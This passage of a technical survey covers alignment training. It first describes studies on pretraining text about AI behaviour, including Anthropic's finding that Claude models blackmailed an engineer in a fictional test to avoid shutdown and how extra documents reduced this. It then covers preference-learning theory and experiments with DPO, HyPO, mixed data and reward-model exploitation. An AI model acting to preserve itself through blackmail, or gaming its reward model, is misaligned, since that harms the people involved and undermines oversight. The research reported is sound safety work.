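Fine-tuning weakened the effect of the added text but didn't remove it. The models' rates of bad choices ranged from 1% to 74% before fine-tuning and from 13% to 46% after it. The good examples also reduced bad choices on the questions without matching documents, from 40% to 6% before fine-tuning and from 29% to 10% after it.

Adding documents in which an AI behaves well worked better than removing the existing text about AI. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on almost no text about AI in such situations doesn't learn what a good choice looks like.

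The drawback was a drop of two to four percentage points in average performance on seven tests of general ability. The researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run per version, so some of these differences may be noise. Their error bars cover only variation in prompt wording.

The most surprising result came from models that read about bad AI behaviour throughout. They made the most bad choices of any trained throughout, but after fine-tuning they made fewer than models trained on ordinary text, 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues compare this to the 4chan result, where early exposure made a bad behaviour easier to remove later. That explanation fits less well here, because the later safety training dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests, not AI systems that deceive or seek power, so it included few examples of the behaviour it was supposed to remove. The models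 had also started to improve before fine-tuning, while still reading documents about bad AI behaviour, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Examples of bad behaviour near the end of pretraining had the opposite effect and did lasting damage. Unlabelled bad text may therefore help only when it comes early in training and is followed by a great deal of other text. Li and colleagues varied its proportion but not its timing, so their experiments can't confirm this.

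### What Anthropic found in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that its Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In the test, the model works as an email agent and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories, because the feedback stage had not prepared it for this kind of setting. Almost all of the safety training in that stage consisted of ordinary conversations, without tools such as email.

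The model behaved considerably better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name, which suggests that the safety training had attached good behaviour to one character. This reversion differs from the kind Ji and colleagues describe, because nobody had trained the model further. The safety training was still in place but didn't extend to the new situation.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training models on more text after pretraining but before fine-tuning. The text consisted of synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and fictional stories about AIs that act well. None of the stories was designed around blackmail or the other test situations. The blackmail rate was still falling as the researchers added documents.

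Training on conversations was more efficient than training on documents, though. In a separate experiment on an already trained model, 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas lowered the average rate of bad behaviour in three such tests from 22% to about 1%. The content of the conversations mattered more than their number. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

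Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the effect of the documents persists through reinforcement learning. They trained three of four versions of a smaller model on the constitution documents, then used reinforcement learning to train all four on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The three versions trained on the documents performed better than the fourth at the start of reinforcement learning and throughout it.

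Fiction helped in this study but did poorly in the experiments of Tice and colleagues. They tried two collections of fiction, one of them classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and both did much worse than their articles about high-stakes choices. Model size may be part of the reason, since a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not generalize from a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* to a question about designing its successor. Anthropic's stories also spelled out the characters' reasons for acting well, whereas much of the text in the novels concerned other characters and the plot. The tests differed too. The blackmail scenario resembles the opening of a thriller, so a model trained on other kinds of stories about AI may continue it differently, while a multiple-choice question has little resemblance to fiction.

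### How long the effect lasts, and when to start

Other evidence on persistence is less favourable. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a study from the same year in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear when the model was then trained on reasoning, and the documents brought no clear improvement in realistic conversations and tasks. The type of later training may explain the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Training on reasoning usually rewards correct answers regardless of the model's character, so it may unintentionally overwrite what the documents taught. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so their test of persistence was milder than the training most current models go through.

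The studies' results also differ on when to start. Korbak and colleagues found a large advantage in using preferences from the beginning. Tice and colleagues got nearly the same final result by adding documents at the very end as by adding them from the beginning, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Adding them slightly earlier, near the end of pretraining, did worse than both, so their results show no simple trend with timing.

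The difference is probably due in part to what the models had to learn. To stop writing toxic text, a model has to change how it continues sentences on every subject, and late feedback has to undo habits formed over billions of tokens. Choosing the better of two written actions may require only a new general expectation about what an AI assistant does, which a model could learn quickly. The 2023 models that received feedback late also received less of it. Those experiments ended when the feedback did, so they measured how well a behaviour is learned, not how well it survives further training.

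*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues for teaching values during pretraining, because later training may wear away values a model learns last and because pretraining offers a much wider range of situations in which to teach them. Its method adds short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, to about 10% of pretraining documents.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared starting safety measures at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, and after 60%. It then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematical text, which can accidentally weaken safety. With the standard method of generating answers, the models that started safety measures at 20% were the safest after this fine-tuning. The paper suggests that a model benefits from first reading general text that is already safe. With another method, SafeBeam, the models that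 started at the beginning were the safest. The best starting point therefore depended partly on how the answers were generated, which developers choose only after training.

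## Stored comparisons and old reward models in online training of language models

When developers start collecting judgements on a new language model's answers, they often already have many judgements on other models' answers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that for Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta started with 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, collected about 1.4 million new ones, and kept the old ones in the training data throughout.

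Old comparisons have the same form as the data collected in the feedback stage. DPO takes the least compute to train on them, because the policy doesn't have to write any answers during training. But other models wrote the answers in the stored data. As training changes the policy, it begins to write answers unlike any in the dataset, and nobody has judged those.

Comparing the policy's current answers fills this gap, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that this often requires consulting a person or a reward model throughout training, which is expensive. As a compromise, the model in the paper's experiments writes one batch of answers before training, and the researchers can mix the resulting comparisons with stored ones.

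A reward model trained on stored comparisons can score the answers that the policy generates during training. Researchers call this an online method because the answers are new, even if all the human judgements were collected beforehand.

### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

For a language model, the coverage ratio compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single actions:

C = max over x and y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

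Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the policy the developer wants to reach, and μ(y|x) is the share of y among the stored answers to x. Suppose π always gives the best answer to a prompt, and that answer makes up 1% of the stored ones. The ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) for that answer is 100. If there are 1,000 comparisons for this prompt, they contain 2,000 answers, so the best answer appears about 20 times. If it scores one point higher than its rivals, it should win about 15 of those comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, which is usually enough to show that it is good. If it makes up only 0.01% of the stored answers, the ratio is 10,000 and there is an 82% chance that it doesn't appear in the 1,000 comparisons.

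The ratio grows quickly with answer length. If the best policy gives each token twice the probability that the stored data does, the ratio is about 1,000 for a ten-token answer and about a million for a twenty-token answer.

### Why DPO needs better coverage than online reinforcement learning

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compared DPO with online reinforcement learning when both start from the same stored comparisons. In most of their analysis, the stored answers come from the reference model. They proved that DPO needs global coverage, meaning the ratio must stay below some limit for every possible policy. Online reinforcement learning needs only what they call local coverage, where the ratio stays below a limit for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model.

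Global coverage is nearly impossible in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. The reference model must give at least one of them a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less, so a policy that always wrote that answer would have a ratio of at least 10⁴⁷.

Leaving out constants, the guarantees are:

- loss with DPO ≤ C_global × √ε
- loss with online reinforcement learning ≤ C_local × √ε

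The loss is the gap to the best policy, and ε is the average squared error in the learned rewards on stored answers. For DPO, the learned rewards are the ones its policy implies. C_local can't be larger than C_global because it covers only some of the policies, so the guarantee for online reinforcement learning is at least as good for the same error.

The proof that DPO can fail uses only three possible answers, which are A, B and gibberish. The reference model gives A and B half the time each and never writes gibberish. People like A and B equally, so the best policy also gives each half the time. Another policy could give A and B 40% of the time each and write gibberish the remaining 20%. DPO's training loss depends only on how A's probability has changed relative to B's, so this policy gets the same loss as the best one.

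The failure can occur even if DPO learns the absolute level of rewards up to a small error, as Song and colleagues assume. Suppose β is 0.1 and the implied rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low. Each answer then gets exp(−0.1), or about 90%, of the probability it should have, and the other 10% can go to the gibberish.

Online reinforcement learning avoids this because the policy generates answers during training. If it generates gibberish, the KL penalty is very large, because the reference model almost never generates gibberish. This argument fails if the reward model can give an unfamiliar answer an unlimited score, so the theorem assumes that scores stay between −R and R. The policy's KL distance from the reference model then can't exceed 2R/β, which is 20 when R is 1 and β is 0.1.

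Even local coverage may be poor. A policy at a KL distance of only 1 can give an answer 10% of the time that the reference model gives once in 200,000 tries. The theorem's guarantee is therefore strong only if the reference model already writes good answers reasonably often.

### HyPO

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds the missing penalty to DPO. At each step, the current policy writes some answers, and training maximises

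DPO objective on stored comparisons − λ × KL distance measured on the new answers

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody has to judge the new answers, and the method needs no reward model.

The researchers tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, and on general chat, where they trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | HyPO |
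|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: win rate | | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: win rate | | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: KL distance | | 69 | 49 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0: win rate adjusted for length | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| MT-Bench: average score | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

HyPO did better than DPO in all of these tests and stayed closer to the reference model. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, training on stored comparisons with DPO made the model worse. HyPO avoided nearly all of that decline but did not improve on the starting model.

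HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than those of a policy trained with ordinary online reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues concede that coverage may not fully explain the advantage of online methods. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than the rewards implied by DPO.

### Adding new judgements

Counting only exact answers often understates a dataset's coverage. Song and colleagues also prove that if a few features of an answer determine its reward, DPO can raise the probability of the best answer even when the dataset doesn't contain it. For example, if comparisons show that people like short answers and polite answers, a model could infer that an answer with both qualities is even better.

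Theories of how to combine old and new comparisons rely on this kind of generalisation. Like BRIDGE, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features. A stored comparison then helps estimate a feature's weight only if the two answers differ in that feature. For example, comparing two equally polite answers doesn't show whether people value politeness.

Xiong and colleagues analyse training that proceeds in rounds. In each round, the learner fits a reward model to all old and new comparisons and computes the best policy under that model. People then compare this policy's answers with those of a second policy, and the choice of the second policy depends on the stored data.

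If the stored comparisons cover the features that distinguish the best policy from the reference model, the reference model can be the second policy. Part of the upper bound on the final loss is then proportional to a constant that grows as this coverage gets worse. If coverage is poor, the second policy should instead generate answers whose difference in reward from the first policy's answers is as uncertain as possible, without moving too far from that policy. Ignoring constants, about d²/ε² new comparisons are then enough to get within ε of the best policy, whatever the stored data contains.

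Nobody has an exact formula for this uncertainty in a large neural network, so developers use rougher methods. For example, Anthropic compared answers from different stages of Claude's training, and Meta varied how randomly Llama 2 picked its words.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, set out to show how far good stored data reduces the number of new comparisons. Despite its name, their algorithm, HPO, is not a version of HyPO. It collects new judgements and trains on them together with a sample of the stored ones, while a bonus encourages the policy to write unfamiliar answers. With d′ as the number of features that the stored comparisons leave almost uncovered, the number of new comparisons needed is roughly proportional to

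d × d′ / ε²

Learning from scratch requires about d²/ε² comparisons in the worst case, so stored data reduces the number of new comparisons to a fraction d′/d of that. With 100 features, stored comparisons that cover 90 of them leave d′ = 10 and would cut the new comparisons to a tenth. If they cover none, the learner needs about as many as it would from scratch. The stored answers don't have to be good, provided they differ in useful ways.

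The formula can't be exactly right, because it doesn't include the number of stored comparisons. If the dataset had a single noisy comparison for each feature, no feature would count as uncovered, and the formula would predict a perfect policy. The proof leaves out the contribution of the covered features, which is smaller than the contribution of the uncovered ones but not zero. The main conclusion, that better coverage leaves less to explore, doesn't depend on the exact fraction.

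The algorithm also has a setting for how many stored comparisons to use in each update. Using too few wastes information, while using too many keeps the policy close to the old answers, so it explores less. Bose and colleagues recommend setting the number in proportion to the planned number of new comparisons.

In a test on an artificial problem with 500 possible answers, 100 features and 500 stored comparisons, HPO did better than online algorithms that had the same total number of comparisons, all of them new. Algorithms trained only on the stored data did poorly. The test is strict because it counts each stored comparison the same as a new one. But the true reward followed the assumed formula exactly, which would never happen with real answers.

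All these guarantees assume that old and new judgements reflect the same preferences. A developer who doubts this could model the old raters' beliefs separately, as warmPref-PS does.

### How much of the gain needs new judgements

Xiong and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated teacher. Offline DPO used 77,000 stored comparisons. Their hybrid method started with 25,000 of these and collected 52,000 new ones over three rounds, for the same total. A third method, multi-step RSO, trained its own reward model on the stored comparisons and used it to select and label new answers, with no new judgements from the teacher. The table shows the teacher's average score for each model's answers.

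| Method | Teacher's judgements | Familiar kind of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| DPO | 77,000 stored | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Multi-step RSO | 77,000 stored | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Hybrid method | 25,000 stored, 52,000 new | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Multi-step RSO achieved about 85% of the hybrid method's gain over DPO on familiar prompts and over 90% on unfamiliar ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from training on new answers rather than from new judgements, as Song and colleagues' theory would suggest. When GPT-4 compared the hybrid model with DPO on 100 familiar prompts, the hybrid model won 42, lost 13 and tied 45. The hybrid model's answers were slightly longer, which may account for some of its advantage.

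The experiment shows that replacing old comparisons with new ones helped. It doesn't show whether the remaining 25,000 old comparisons helped, because it had no baseline trained from scratch on only the 77,000 new ones.

### Varying the share and source of stored answers

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, included the missing baseline. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models with DPO on stored pairs, on pairs generated by the starting model, or on an equal mixture of both, keeping the total number of pairs the same. They used a large reward model in place of human judges. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with stored pairs from the UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 datasets.

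| Training data | Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.5% | 24.4% | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Stored pairs only | 14.2% | 27.9% | 14.7% | 24.8% |
| New pairs only | 15.2% | 27.3% | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| Stored pairs with HyPO | 18.1% | 27.9% | 18.2% | 27.2% |
| Half stored, half new | 20.6% | 29.4% | 21.1% | 29.1% |

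Replacing half the new pairs with stored ones raised the win rate by two to six percentage points. In the UltraFeedback tests, an equal split also did better than the other proportions the researchers tried. The mixture beat HyPO, but the mixture had an advantage because HyPO gets no judgements on its new answers.

Stored and new pairs were useful for different tasks. Training Llama 3.1 only on new pairs, rather than only on stored ones, raised its win rate by about six points in maths and seven in coding, but lowered it by about three points in creative writing and in personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi suggest that new pairs help most where answers are clearly right or wrong, while stored pairs help where people's tastes differ.

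The quality of the answers mattered more than their variety in making the mixture work. When the researchers made the model's own answers more varied, by sampling more randomly or by asking for a different answer each time, the resulting models did worse than the one trained on the mixture, because the additional answers were often poor. Results improved further when the researchers kept only the best 40% of the stored pairs and mixed them with the same number of new ones.

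The stored answers in UltraFeedback came from many models, including GPT-4, which was much stronger than the models being trained. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning to write like a better model. Stored answers from weaker models might help less or do harm.

*AIR* (2025) also found that a mixture worked best. For each instruction, it made four pairs from a pool of four answers by the model being trained and four by other models. Pairing one of the model's own answers with each of the four outside answers gave an average score 1.38 points higher than pairing only outside answers, and 2.56 points higher than pairing only the model's own new answers, which was the worst of the three choices. One likely reason is that a mixed pair directly compares what the model does now with what another model would do.

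### Varying the age of the comparisons

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how to use comparisons of answers from earlier versions of the same model. They trained a small language model over four rounds. In each round, the language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a larger reward model compared them as the simulated teacher, and a small new reward model learned from the comparisons. The language model then trained on the new reward model's scores and could exploit any errors in them.

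The researchers trained the small reward model on only the latest comparisons, on all the comparisons so far, or on a sample drawn from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data. Training on all the comparisons worked much better than the other two options. Exploitation of the reward model also tended to decrease from round to round, but some remained after the fourth round in every version, including those that averaged the scores or weights of old reward models.

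This result suggests that a developer shouldn't discard old comparisons just because the policy has changed. It doesn't show that an old comparison is worth as much as a new one, because keeping everything also meant having four times as many comparisons by the last round.

Reusing old policies was riskier than reusing old comparisons. When each round started from the previous round's policy, training often failed to recover from early exploitation of the reward model. Results were worst when training combined this starting point with the limited sample from every round. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was more robust, as it was for π\*0.6 and ILR, but it left the policy less room to improve.

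### Old reward models as sources of answers

An old reward model can be useful even when the comparisons used to train it are no longer available. A developer might have one trained on comparisons in another language, and also a rule-based score such as ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one an expert wrote. None of these scores exactly matches what current users want, and the developer may not know which comes closest.

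Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use scores from old reward models only to choose which answers people should compare. The new human comparisons determine what the policy learns, unlike in the Atari experiments, where agents exploited frozen reward models.

Each old reward model implies a source policy, the one that would be best if the model's scores were correct. The learner should collect answers from the source policy that best covers the truly best policy. It can't measure this coverage directly, but Huang and colleagues show that the KL penalty links coverage to a policy's value, which is easier to estimate. A policy's value is its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model.

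Suppose answer A is worth 1 point and answer B is worth 0.9, and the reference model gives each half the time. A policy that gives A only 1% of the time covers the best answer poorly. Without a KL penalty, it still averages 0.90 points, only 0.1 less than the best possible, so its poor coverage barely lowers its value. With a KL penalty and a β of 1, the best policy gives A about 52% of the time and has a value of 0.95. The one-sided policy has a value of only 0.26 because it is so far from the reference model. With the penalty, a policy whose value is close to the best must therefore give a reasonable probability to everything the best policy does.

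The general result is

coverage ratio ≤ 1 + k × (value of the best policy − value of this policy)/β

Here the coverage ratio is an average over the best policy's answers, and 1 is perfect. If rewards run from 0 to R, k is roughly exp(2R/β). With R and β both 1, k is about 9, and a policy whose value is 0.1 below the best has a ratio of at most 1.9. With a β of 0.1, the limit for the same gap is nearly 500 million. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit on the coverage ratio when the penalty is strong, but guarantees almost nothing when it is weak.

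### Choosing a source and avoiding negative transfer

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, transfer policy optimization (TPO), uses a fixed share of its comparisons for ordinary online learning. For the rest, it collects answers from whichever candidate policy has the highest estimated value. Its estimates for the source policies are deliberately optimistic, with a bonus that shrinks each time the learner tries that source. The learner therefore tries every source and drops poor ones as evidence accumulates.

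In what the paper calls self-transfer, the learner regularly trains a new policy on all the comparisons collected so far and adds it to the list of candidates alongside the old policies. Its estimated value is deliberately pessimistic, so it replaces a source only when the data gives good reason to think it is better. Because this policy improves while the sources stay fixed, the learner can eventually do without the sources.

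The sources matter most while the number of comparisons, T, is below about W²/Δ², where W is the number of sources and Δ is the gap in value between the best source and the best possible policy. With four sources, that threshold is 1,600 comparisons if the gap is 0.1 and 160,000 if it is 0.01, ignoring constants. Until then, regret depends on the number of sources rather than on the complexity of the language model, which is usually far greater. After that, learning relies mainly on self-transfer, and regret grows in proportion to √T regardless of the quality of the sources.

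This safeguard limits negative transfer but doesn't prevent it entirely, because the learner has to use some comparisons to find out that a source is bad. A rough version of the guarantee allows the regret from transfer to be up to 1/α times that of ordinary learning, where α is the share of comparisons reserved for ordinary learning. If α is a quarter, the limit is four times the regret of ordinary learning. A more precise version shows that this disadvantage disappears with enough comparisons.

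### Results on news summaries

The full algorithm needs too much computation for a large model, so Huang and colleagues tested a simpler version. It chooses the source whose answers most often beat the current policy's in new comparisons. If no source beats the current policy, it uses the current policy's answers. A low win rate against a good policy is a sign of poor coverage, although a high one doesn't guarantee good coverage.

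The researchers trained T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, to summarise news articles over three rounds. A reward model acted as the simulated teacher. The four sources were two similarity scores, ROUGE and BERTScore, and two larger models from the same family, T5-base and T5-large. The table gives the method's win rate against three alternatives, averaged over three runs.

| Round | Against learning without sources | Against using only ROUGE | Against using only T5-large |
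|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 53.3% | 50.6% |

ROUGE was the worst source and T5-large the best. The method performed about as well as using T5-large from the start, without advance information about which source was best. By the third round, the policy was better than the sources, and the method went back to using the policy's own answers. That may be why it finished slightly ahead of the version that kept using T5-large.

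The gains were modest, since a win rate of 54% means that the method's summary lost to the one from ordinary online learning in 46 of 100 comparisons. A bad source also did little damage in this test, since the method beat using ROUGE alone by about as much as it beat using no source. The safeguard might matter more with an actively misleading source, such as a reward model that favours confident but false summaries, but these experiments did not include one.
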